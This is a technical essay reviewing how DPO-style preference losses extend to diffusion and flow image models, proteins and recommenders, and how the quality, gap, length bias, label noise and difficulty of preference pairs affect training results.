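Zeng and colleagues' claim of better accuracy with fewer calls across the benchmarks holds for ReTool-32B and for both models on GSM8K, but Qwen3-8B lost ten points on AIME 2024 and made more calls on AIME 2025. The AIME figures are weak evidence in either direction because the competition has only 30 problems a year. Every AIME score in the table is a whole number of problems out of 30, which would rarely happen if the scores were averaged over several attempts. If each score comes from a single attempt per problem, its standard error is about nine points.

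### Images: denoising errors in place of probabilities

Image generators test the premise about probabilities much harder. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a developer mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε, in proportions set by a time step t, and the network predicts the noise from the mixture:

x_t = a_t · x₀ + b_t · ε

error = |ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)|²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, drawing the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the prediction. Many sequences of steps can end in the same image, so the image's probability is the total probability of all those sequences, which is infeasible to compute.

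Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which avoids computing an output's total probability by comparing whole sequences of denoising steps. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both describe the method. The log-ratio of a sequence is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. Each step is Gaussian, with the same spread under the policy and the reference model. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the mean, and the constants cancel in the ratio. So the log-ratio of one step is proportional to the reference model's squared error minus the policy's.

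A dataset contains only finished images, not the steps that led to them. Diffusion-DPO therefore adds fresh noise to each finished image to stand in for a point on its path, and it uses one random time step per pair instead of all of them. With

change(y) = error of the policy on y − error of the reference model on y

the loss becomes

L = −average of log σ(−β̄ · [change(y_w) − change(y_l)])

β̄ combines β with the number of time steps and a weighting that is constant in practice. The policy gets a low loss by predicting the noise in the preferred image better than the reference model does, relative to how it does on the dispreferred one. Each pair still takes four numbers, but they are now errors.

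*ColorFLUX* (2026), a paper on colouring old photographs, describes the change as replacing each log-likelihood with an evidence lower bound, a computable number that never exceeds the true value. The margin adds two of these bounds and subtracts two others, so the result can be higher or lower than the true margin. It also varies with the noise and time step that the computer randomly draws, whereas the margin of a pair of texts is exact.

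Newer image generators often use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, the direction from the image to the noise, instead of the noise itself, and generation follows a deterministic path. A deterministic step has no spread and so no useful probability. Li and colleagues replace the path with a random process that has the same distribution of images at every time step, which makes each step Gaussian again. The same derivation then gives the same loss, with velocity errors in place of noise errors. Li and colleagues present earlier work as limited to diffusion models, but *ColorFLUX* uses the same replacement and credits it to other researchers.

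### What had to change for images

The same loss works for images, but with settings that differ by orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues give 2,500 as a typical value of β̄, while β for text is usually 0.1 or less. β̄ is larger because it multiplies much smaller numbers. At 2,500, the value inside the logistic function reaches 1 when the policy's error falls by 0.0002 on the preferred image and rises by 0.0002 on the other. Fu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10⁻⁹ for its larger successor SDXL, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for text. They trained for 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each, or about 4.1 million pairs in total.

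The pairs usually come from Pick-a-Pic v2, which contains 851,293 human choices between images from early generators, including these two models. Li and colleagues trained on it and scored the results with automatic judges. The table gives two of these scores on the dataset's test prompts; higher is better.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5: PickScore | Stable Diffusion 1.5: HPSv3 | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: HPSv3 |
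|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2075 | 3.71 | 0.2229 | 6.66 |
| SFT | 0.2137 | 4.73 | 0.2171 | 6.01 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2119 | 4.38 | 0.2271 | 7.16 |
| Linear-DPO | 0.2177 | 5.25 | 0.2283 | 7.16 |

DPO improved both models, but imitation did better than DPO on the older model and made SDXL worse. The likely reason is the age of the images. Many came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or an even older version, so copying them pulls SDXL back toward weaker work. A comparison between two mediocre images can still indicate which way to move. (The section "How good the two completions must be, and how different" takes this up.)

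Linear-DPO is Li and colleagues' modification of DPO for image models. They argue that DPO reduces the weight on each pair too quickly for image training, which needs many small corrections to fine detail, though a quick reduction is acceptable for text. Linear-DPO changes the weight from β̄ · σ(z) to 0.2z + 0.5, kept between 0.01 and 1. Here z is β̄ times the difference in square brackets above, and it becomes more negative as the model learns the pair. Linear-DPO also lets the reference model slowly follow the policy.

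Linear-DPO's results are good, but the explanation for them is doubtful. The linear weight is lower than σ(z) when z is between about −1.8 and −4.6, so it fades faster there. At z = −3, for example, it is 0.01, while σ(z) is 0.047. The contrast with text is also weaker than it seems, because the best values of β for chat keep the weight on most pairs nearly constant. The gains may come more from the moving reference model, or from taking the factor β̄ out of the weight, which let the team use an ordinary SFT learning rate. On SDXL, Linear-DPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO is small.

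### The same failure in images

Likelihood displacement has a counterpart in diffusion models. The loss depends only on the difference between two changes in error, so a model can lower it while getting worse at both images. With β̄ = 2,500:

| | Change in error, preferred image | Change in error, dispreferred image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on one, worse on the other | −0.0002 | +0.0002 | 0.313 |
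| Worse on both | +0.0010 | +0.0014 | 0.313 |

Fu and colleagues observed the second pattern when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5. The margin grew as intended, but the errors on both images rose, and with longer training the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

As the section on displacement explained, the push on the dispreferred output can only be so strong before the preferred one gets worse. Diffusion-SDPO estimates this limit at every training step from gradients at the network's output, and sets the strength of the push to the limit times a safety factor, 1 − μ. This barely slows training, with each step taking 184 seconds instead of 183.

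Averaged over five automatic judges, images from ordinary DPO won 66.8% of comparisons with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, and images from the safeguarded version won 77.3%. But the safeguarded version used a μ of 0.9 on this model, so the push on the dispreferred image was at most a tenth of the limit. This made training close to imitation, and plain SFT scored about as well as safeguarded DPO, with 0.2168 against 0.2174 on PickScore and 0.662 against 0.621 on ImageReward. On this model, the safeguard may have helped mainly by making DPO more like SFT.

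SDXL is a better test because SFT harms it. The safeguard raised DPO's PickScore on SDXL from 0.2288 to 0.2308, while SFT scored 0.2228. This gain is smaller than the difference between two laboratories' scores for ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues measured 0.2325 for ordinary DPO on SDXL with HPSv2 test prompts, although both teams had almost the same score for the model before training. Evaluation settings can evidently affect the score more than either team's improvement to the loss.

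Fu and colleagues also trained Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, on about 33,000 pairs from the two tasks. Ordinary DPO ran without trouble on this new kind of model but hardly changed its score on the editing benchmark GEdit-EN, which went from 6.42 to 6.43. The safeguarded version reached 6.60.

### A generator with no probabilities at all

*D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) moves further from the original setting by leaving the image model unchanged and training only its sampler, which sets how much noise to remove at each step and how strongly to follow the prompt. The sampler is deterministic, so it produces exactly one image for a given prompt and starting noise. Every other image has zero probability, so a log-ratio between two images from a dataset isn't meaningful.

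Their solution is to invent a distribution that gives each image y a probability proportional to exp(−α · distance between y and the sampler's actual output). As in DPO's own derivation, the normalising constant is the same for both images and cancels. The result is a DPO loss in which distances replace log-probabilities, and training moves the sampler's output toward the preferred image relative to the rejected one.

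The preference pairs don't need a human judge either. Kim and colleagues run the current sampler twice from the same noise, once with few steps and once with many, and treat the image that took more steps as the preferred one. The preferred images get better as the sampler improves. Kim and colleagues report better images than those from methods that train a fast sampler to copy a fixed slow one.

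The method shows that DPO's loss requires only a score for each output, with a normalising constant that cancels. It also loosens the connection with RLHF, because nobody samples from this invented distribution, whereas the model does sample from the best policy in DPO's derivation. Whether the method works then depends on the chosen distance, which DPO's theory does not cover.

### Proteins ranked by measurement

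Protein design looks much closer to text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and some protein models generate the chain one amino acid at a time. The probability of a sequence is then the product of each amino acid's probability given those before it, so DPO, IPO and ORPO all apply without change. Other protein models fill in hidden positions using the sequence on both sides. They don't define such a product, so developers have to approximate the sequence's probability, as with diffusion models.

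Laboratory measurements can determine which of two outputs is preferred. If one protein variant stays folded up to 62 °C and another only up to 55 °C, the first is preferred when the goal is stability. Measuring a thousand variants of one protein yields 499,500 pairs, though the pairs contain no more information than the thousand measurements.

Turning measurements into pairs discards the size of the difference and can turn small errors into wrong labels. Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 1 °C. If two variants truly differ by 1 °C, the measured order is wrong 24% of the time, but if they differ by 3 °C, it is wrong less than 2% of the time. Leaving out pairs with small measured differences is a simple way to avoid many wrong labels, but ordinary chat data rarely allow this because they contain no measurement of the difference.

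Likelihood displacement is a particular worry for proteins. Variants in a laboratory dataset often differ at only a few positions, so the gradients for the preferred and rejected sequences can be nearly parallel. The probability these sequences lose may then go to sequences that no one has tested. Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from folding, whereas most of the nearby alternatives to a chat answer are harmless rewordings.

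### ORPO and recommendations

Recommendation can take the same form. The prompt lists what a user has watched or bought, the preferred completion is the title of the item the user chose next, and the dispreferred completion is the title of one the user didn't choose. A single-stage method such as ORPO is attractive here because a recommender has to learn the format and the catalogue as well as the preferences.

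The data are weaker than they look, since a user who didn't choose a film may not have disliked it or even noticed it. ORPO's averaging over tokens can also give very different scores to two films that the model considers almost equally likely. For example, one title might be a single token with a probability of 0.01. Another might have four tokens, the first with a probability of 0.01 and the rest with 0.95 each, because the start of a title nearly determines the remainder.

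| | Probability of the whole title | Per-token average, P | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token title | 0.0100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Four-token title | 0.0086 | 0.304 | 0.437 |

The odds differ by a factor of 43. ORPO's preference term is only 0.02 if the user chose the film with the long title, as if the model had already learned the pair, and 3.79 if the user chose the other film. Averaging makes sense for prose, where long answers would otherwise always look improbable, but here the average mostly reflects how many predictable tokens a title has. Giving each item its own single token would solve this, since P would then be the actual probability of recommending it.

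### How widely IPO and ORPO have been tried

DPO has been tried on far more kinds of output than the other two losses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists preference methods by the type of data they were tested on. It marks DPO as tested on text and Diffusion-DPO on images, but has no mark for IPO under text, speech, images or movement. This fits IPO's original paper, which used bandit problems. Gorbatovski and colleagues have since tested IPO thoroughly on summaries, chat and mathematics, all of which are text.

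The mathematics of IPO also applies outside text. Its loss uses the same margin as DPO's, so the denoising errors could go into IPO's squared loss just as they go into DPO's logistic loss, though β would need tuning from scratch.

ORPO is harder to apply to continuous outputs such as images, where a model assigns densities instead of probabilities. DPO and IPO use only ratios of probabilities, and ratios of densities also make sense. ORPO needs the odds P/(1 − P), which are negative when P is a density greater than 1. This problem doesn't arise if a model builds images from discrete tokens. Alfano and colleagues also applied ORPO to a simulated robot, so it isn't limited to text.

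For diffusion models, ORPO's three developers and others proposed MaPO, which also drops the reference model. Li and colleagues measured a PickScore of 0.2232 for MaPO on SDXL, barely above the original model's 0.2229 and below Diffusion-DPO's 0.2271. Fu and colleagues found MaPO slightly ahead of Diffusion-DPO on the same model, 0.2293 to 0.2288. These results conflict, so they don't show which method is better for images. They are also weak evidence about ORPO, since MaPO uses a different loss.

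### Does training in one domain improve another?

Even if a loss works in every domain, a model trained with it might learn only about the domain its preference pairs come from. Transfer is most reliable when the new data resembles the training data. When Li and colleagues trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic, its PickScore also rose on two other collections of prompts for the same task, from 0.2266 to 0.2295 and from 0.2288 to 0.2325. The tool-use experiment tested a slightly larger change, from school problems to competition problems, with mixed results.

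Gopalan and colleagues tested transfer between less similar domains with Llama 3.1 8B. DPO raised the model's MMLU-Pro score by 1.7 points when the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback's general instructions, about 8% of the 21.2-point gain from pairs based on MMLU-Pro's own questions. AuxDPO gained far more from the same general pairs, so the amount of transfer also depends on the loss.

Preference training in one domain can also make a model worse in another. In some cases, DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Gains from training on a mixture of domains don't by themselves show that one domain helped another. Ovis-U1 improved at both generating and editing images after safeguarded training on pairs from both tasks, but without separate runs on each task, we can't tell whether either set of pairs helped with the other task. For now, a developer who wants better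 results in a domain should collect pairs from that domain and check for losses in others.

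## How good the two completions must be, and how different

SFT needs preferred completions that are good compared with what the model already writes. DPO and IPO might mainly need them to be much better than the dispreferred ones, because their losses only compare the two completions in each pair. Diffusion-DPO, for example, improved SDXL with images that were too poor for SFT.

### Learning from two weak answers

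Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that the difference in quality between two answers, or delta, can be enough for a model to learn from. A model could then improve by training on pairs in which both answers are worse than its own. Their simplest test measures an answer's quality by its number of bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

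| Training | Headings in the preferred answer | Headings in the dispreferred answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised that number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the number, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the increase came from the difference within the pairs and not from DPO training itself.

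No answer in the DPO data had more than three headings, but the trained model went beyond three. This would be a great success if more headings made answers better. But the loss contains no information about which differences the developer wanted, so training can amplify anything that regularly separates preferred from dispreferred completions in the same way, including features the developer didn't want.

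The effect also appears with general quality, but is much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed all answers from UltraFeedback by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. In another test, they paired the 8B model's own answers with the 3B model's and always labelled the 8B answer as preferred. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

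| | Before | SFT on the preferred answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Reversing the pairs in the last row lowered the score to 63.2. The 8B model's gains are small enough that I wouldn't rely much on either alone, but the contrast with SFT is large.

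### Matching a recipe that used much stronger models

The most practical result concerns Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. Its preference data contain answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and using GPT-4o to choose between them cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but skipped the judging. They took every preferred answer from one small model and every dispreferred answer from an even smaller one.

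| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | Several, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

These are averages over eleven benchmarks. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with the small models' pairs and 54.8 with its original preference data. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, its labels matched the rule "the larger model is better" 80.5% of the time, and training on those labels gave a slightly lower average of 62.9.

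Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same average score as Tülu-3-8B-SFT but is much stronger in mathematics, scoring 63.1% on the MATH benchmark against the larger model's 31.2%. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from imitating a model that is better at it. The 1.5B model gives clearer evidence that a weaker model's answers can help. It solves 66.2% of GSM8K problems and Tülu-3-8B-SFT solves 76.0%, yet training Tülu-3-8B-SFT with the 1.5B model's answers as the preferred ones raised its score to 79.8%.

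To test how much the two answers must differ in quality, Geng and colleagues built 21 preference datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered mostly when it was below the level of the model being trained. Above that level, better preferred answers added little under DPO but continued to improve results under SFT.

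However, pairing answers from the 72B model with answers from the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse than it was before training. Both answers in a pair became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both are much better than anything the trained model would write.

These results may not hold for ORPO. The experiments used DPO, with one successful check on SimPO, and neither method's loss includes an imitation term. ORPO's loss has an imitation term that dominates at the usual settings, so ORPO would probably copy the weak answers, much as SFT did.

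A delta can also point the wrong way on a particular quality. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B model on most benchmarks but easier to jailbreak. After training on that pair, Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the reversed delta, but that can explain only part of the drop. Resistance also fell to 82.0% with the Llama pairs, where the larger model was more resistant, and to 79.1% with Tülu 3's own data. The researchers suggest that the prompts, which all these datasets share, explain the general decline.

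### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a vector of weights that sorts random points into two classes. The model's accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and the true one. The angle is 36° at 80% accuracy, 54° at 70%, and 72° at 60%.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and learns to prefer the labels of a 70% accurate teacher to those of a 60% accurate one. On average, each update moves the student's vector along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker one's. The component of this difference along the true vector is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.28. This component is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the better one, however bad both are. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right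 angles to the student's own errors and so rarely reinforce them. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

The improvement can be tiny. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%, and training forever lowers it to 57%, because the teachers' errors eventually outweigh everything else. The theorem explains why a gain is possible and why training has to stop in time, but it doesn't explain gains of six points in a language model.

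### The case for better preferred answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained on different combinations of those answers. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

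| Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the dispreferred answer moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred one moved it by 10.7. But a better preferred answer also widens the gap to the worst one, so Pan and colleagues ran another comparison to separate the effect of quality from that of the gap. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better preferred answers raised the score from 24.3% to 33.0%. With identical preferred answers, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the score only from 31.6% to 33.0%.

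They support this with a formula. If the preferred and dispreferred answers are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

With β = 1 and dispreferred answers from the reference model, this is π_w, so perfect training would only reproduce the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred answers set a ceiling. But developers use much smaller values of β, so the exponent 1/β amplifies every difference between the two distributions. The best policy can then lie far beyond the preferred answers, as the headings test shows in practice.

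### How much the findings conflict

The results of the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. All of Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback datasets improved the AlpacaEval score, including one with poor preferred answers and a small gap, which raised it to 21.3%. Their finding that a wider gap adds little also fits the plateau Geng and colleagues found.

The two papers disagree about preferred answers that are already better than the model's own. Pan and colleagues' best answers clearly were, since imitating them without any dispreferred answers raised the AlpacaEval score to 35.8%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each paper measures performance. Across the seven combinations in the table, accuracy on GSM8K varied only between 78.6% and 80.8%. AlpacaEval is one of the eleven benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average, so even a ten-point gain on it would raise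 that average by less than one point.

I think weak pairs can work if the preferred answers are not far below the model's own level, and that better answers are still worth having for chat, though not strictly necessary even there. The pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B brought the same starting model to 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, about as high as Pan and colleagues' best dataset did, although the prompts were different.

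The dispreferred answer can matter too. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares 21 datasets whose answers come from different points in each prompt's reward distribution. Taking the dispreferred answer from about two standard deviations below the mean was critical. Under the paper's assumption that rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five sampled answers falls that low only 11% of the time.

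### Length and other unwanted differences

Length is the standard example of a difference that nobody meant to teach. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the preferred completions in their data are often longer. When GPT-4o relabelled the small Qwen models' answers, the model trained on the new labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer than the model trained on the original labels, although both datasets contained the same answers.

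Pan and colleagues' formula illustrates how a small difference in length can grow. Suppose a model has the same chance of stopping after every token and writes 200 tokens on average. The preferred answers also average 200 tokens and the dispreferred ones 180, and they are otherwise alike. At β = 1 the best policy averages 225 tokens, and at β = 0.2 it averages 451. At β = 0.1 there is no finite average, because the loss always favours a longer answer. Real training stops long before this optimum, but it pushes the model towards longer answers from the start.

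The simplest remedy is to balance the data, either by keeping pairs of similar length or by ensuring the shorter answer wins about as often as the longer one. Good results don't require longer preferred answers. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the preferred answers averaged 709 tokens and the dispreferred ones 777, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

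A change to the loss can also help. R-DPO, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces β · margin with

β · margin + α · (length of y_w − length of y_l)

Length then accounts for part of the preference for a longer winner from the start, so the pair gets less weight. With α = 0.01, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer gets a starting weight of 0.27β instead of 0.5β, and one that is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73β. Published results are mixed. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that R-DPO beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral 7B, 17.4% to 15.1%, but lost slightly with Llama 3 8B, 17.6% to 18.2%. SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, scored 21.5% with Mistral and 22.0% with Llama.

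Length is the easiest of these problems to deal with because it is easy to measure. Tone, formatting, stock phrases and patterns typical of a particular source model can distinguish chosen from rejected completions just as reliably.

### Pairs that differ in as little as possible

Another approach is to make the preferred answer by editing the dispreferred one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts, then had GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model, improve each answer while changing little. For comparison, they built a second dataset from the same prompts, with Llama's answers as the dispreferred ones and answers GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch as the preferred ones. For a third dataset, they used GPT-4-turbo only to choose between two of Llama's answers.

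They trained with several losses, including APO-Zero, the pointwise loss from the earlier comparison of eight methods. The table gives the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints. They used the June and August 2024 versions of the test.

| Preferred answer | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-Zero, June | APO-Zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
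| GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |
| Better of two answers by Llama | +0.6 | +2.7 | +0.0 | +2.2 |

Under DPO, the revisions did five to seven points better than the answers written from scratch. SFT on the from-scratch answers improved the model slightly, by 0.5 and 2.7 points, so the answers themselves were fine. The problem was pairing them with Llama's answers. The two models differ in many ways unrelated to correctness, and DPO can lower its loss by learning any of these differences, so a high-quality preferred answer doesn't guarantee a useful pair.

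The evidence that revisions work better than ordinary judging is weaker. The best-known result from this work, a gain of 7.65 points, came from APO-Zero at its best checkpoint on the June test. DPO gained at most 0.55 points on that test with the same data, and on average it did no better with revisions than with the judge's choices. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also trained for 18 passes over the data, which gives a model far more time than usual to exploit irrelevant differences.

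The revisions also had a length bias. Training on them with DPO made the model's answers 966 characters longer, compared with 341 for the judged pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest instructing the reviser not to add length. Pairs can also be so similar that they have hardly any useful difference, and filtering by CHES score helps with this. A good pair differs clearly in quality and as little as possible in other ways.

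### Wrong labels

Random label errors weaken the preference signal, and they reverse it if they flip more than half the labels. If they flip 20%, a completion that should win 75% of its comparisons appears to win 65%. For IPO, this shrinks all differences between average win rates to 60% of their true size. With enough data, multiplying β by 0.6 would fully correct for this. For DPO, stronger preferences shrink proportionally more. The log-odds of a 75% win rate fall from 1.10 to 0.62, while those of a 99% win rate fall from 4.60 to 1.35.

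Robust DPO, or rDPO, corrects for a known error rate ε. Let ℓ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and ℓ′ the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) · ℓ − ε · ℓ′] / (1 − 2ε)

When the loss is averaged over random flips, the ℓ′ terms cancel, leaving the loss with correct labels. But developers rarely know the flip rate ε, and the most common errors are not random. For example, a judge that always favours the longer answer has the same bias on every pair, and this kind of correction cannot remove it.

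A developer can also give less weight to doubtful labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) trained small models of 125 and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in three datasets, then used them to label the rest. In preference training, each pair's loss was multiplied by the small model's confidence in its label, from 0 when both answers were equally likely to be the better one to 1 when the choice was certain. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the answer from the SFT model it started from, as a share of prompts averaged over the three datasets.

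| | Human labels | Earlier method's labels, unweighted | Afzali and colleagues' labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |

The last two columns differ in both labels and weighting, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from weighting. The unweighted labels come from an earlier method by Tao and Li, which trains the small model with SFT and DPO and uses it to compare the two answers. Afzali and colleagues train it as a reward model instead. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, the earlier method's labels agreed with the human ones only about 52% of the time, and the new labels about 63%. A cleaner test kept the new labels and changed only the weights. On HH-RLHF, a Qwen model scored 75.2% with weights from 0 to 1 and 70.1%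 with weights from 0.5 to 1, which treat the pairs more equally.

Surprisingly, labels so close to chance did about as well as human ones. But the comparison is not quite fair, because each model started from SFT on the answers its own labels preferred, so each was measured against a different baseline. The main results also come from single runs.

Tolerance for label errors varies a lot between tasks. In Alfano and colleagues' robot experiment, flipping 30% of the labels reduced DPO's reward by more than half.

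### Ties and degrees of preference

If raters are evenly split between two answers, the DPO margin that fits their preferences is zero, so training on a tied pair pushes the model to keep the odds it started with. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such pairs in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For Chinese–English translation, they used a 7-billion-parameter model to produce 32 translations of each sentence. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

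Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training kept the model closer to the reference model and made its translations worse at nearly every level of KL divergence. The same happened with French–English translation and Reddit summaries. This supports the common practice of discarding tied pairs, which Meta followed for Llama 3.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also changed the loss to treat a tie as a separate outcome. In one version, the probability of a win becomes σ(β · margin − α), and part of the remaining probability goes to a tie. They set α = log 3, so two equal answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Labelled ties then push the margin toward zero instead of counting as narrow wins. With this loss, ties no longer harmed performance and still kept the policy near the reference model. This is useful when tie labels already exist, but it gives little reason to collect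 them.

Many datasets also record how much better the winner is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put this information into the loss:

−log σ(β · margin − offset)

The offset grows with the difference in score between the answers. A pair with an offset of 2 starts with a weight of 0.88β instead of 0.5β, and keeps pushing the model for longer. The tests used GPT-2-large, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and picked out the runs with the highest reward at each level of KL divergence. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs 66% did. Results for avoiding toxic text were similar, at 100%, 100% and 57% for three sizes of dataset. These percentages don't measure how much higher the reward was with the offset. The offset also can't be more accurate than the scores it is computed from,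 which for chat often come from a judge with the usual biases.

### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Even correctly labelled pairs can do harm. Gao and colleagues randomly split a preference dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and measured its loss on each pair in the other. They repeated this with the halves swapped and with new splits, training six models in all, and defined difficult pairs as those with the highest average loss. The ranking is quite stable, since four models from different families learned the same 300 test pairs in much the same order, whichever half of the data they had trained on.

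The team then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs sorted from easy to difficult. Performance rose at first, then fell by an average of 9.4 points in win rate on UltraFeedback once training reached the difficult pairs. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as training on them in sorted order, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

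Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% didn't prevent the decline, so wrong labels probably don't explain it. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into every batch didn't prevent it either. Gao and colleagues conclude that these pairs require distinctions the model can't make. In support of this, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion one. But the difficult pairs could instead be near-ties, which would also have a high loss and be useless with either label. The effect of model size favours Gao and colleagues' explanation, though a larger model may also be better at telling near-ties apart.

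Training only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave large gains on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Mistral 7B, raw | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| DPO on the easiest half | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

The DPO baselines come from another paper, so some of the gap may be due to tuning. The raw win rates also grew more than the length-controlled ones, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. I suspect the selection contributes to this. A model that has picked up the length bias can easily predict the preference when the longer answer wins, so the filter is more likely to keep those pairs.

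### Checks before training

Most of these problems are visible in the data. A few hundred prompts and some cheap trial runs are enough for the following checks.

- Have the model answer a sample of the prompts, and score its answers together with both completions. If the preferred completions are far below the model's own answers, expect little. If the average gap within pairs is below about half a point on a five-point scale, look for clearer pairs.
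- Count how often the longer completion wins. In 1,000 pairs with no length bias, the share should be between about 47% and 53%. Do the same for headings, lists, refusals and the name of the source model. A simple classifier that sees only such features should not be able to predict the labels well.
- Label a few hundred pairs again, independently. If the errors are random, an agreement of 82% between two equally good labellers means that each is wrong about 10% of the time. With an AI judge, show the two answers in both orders and treat the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.
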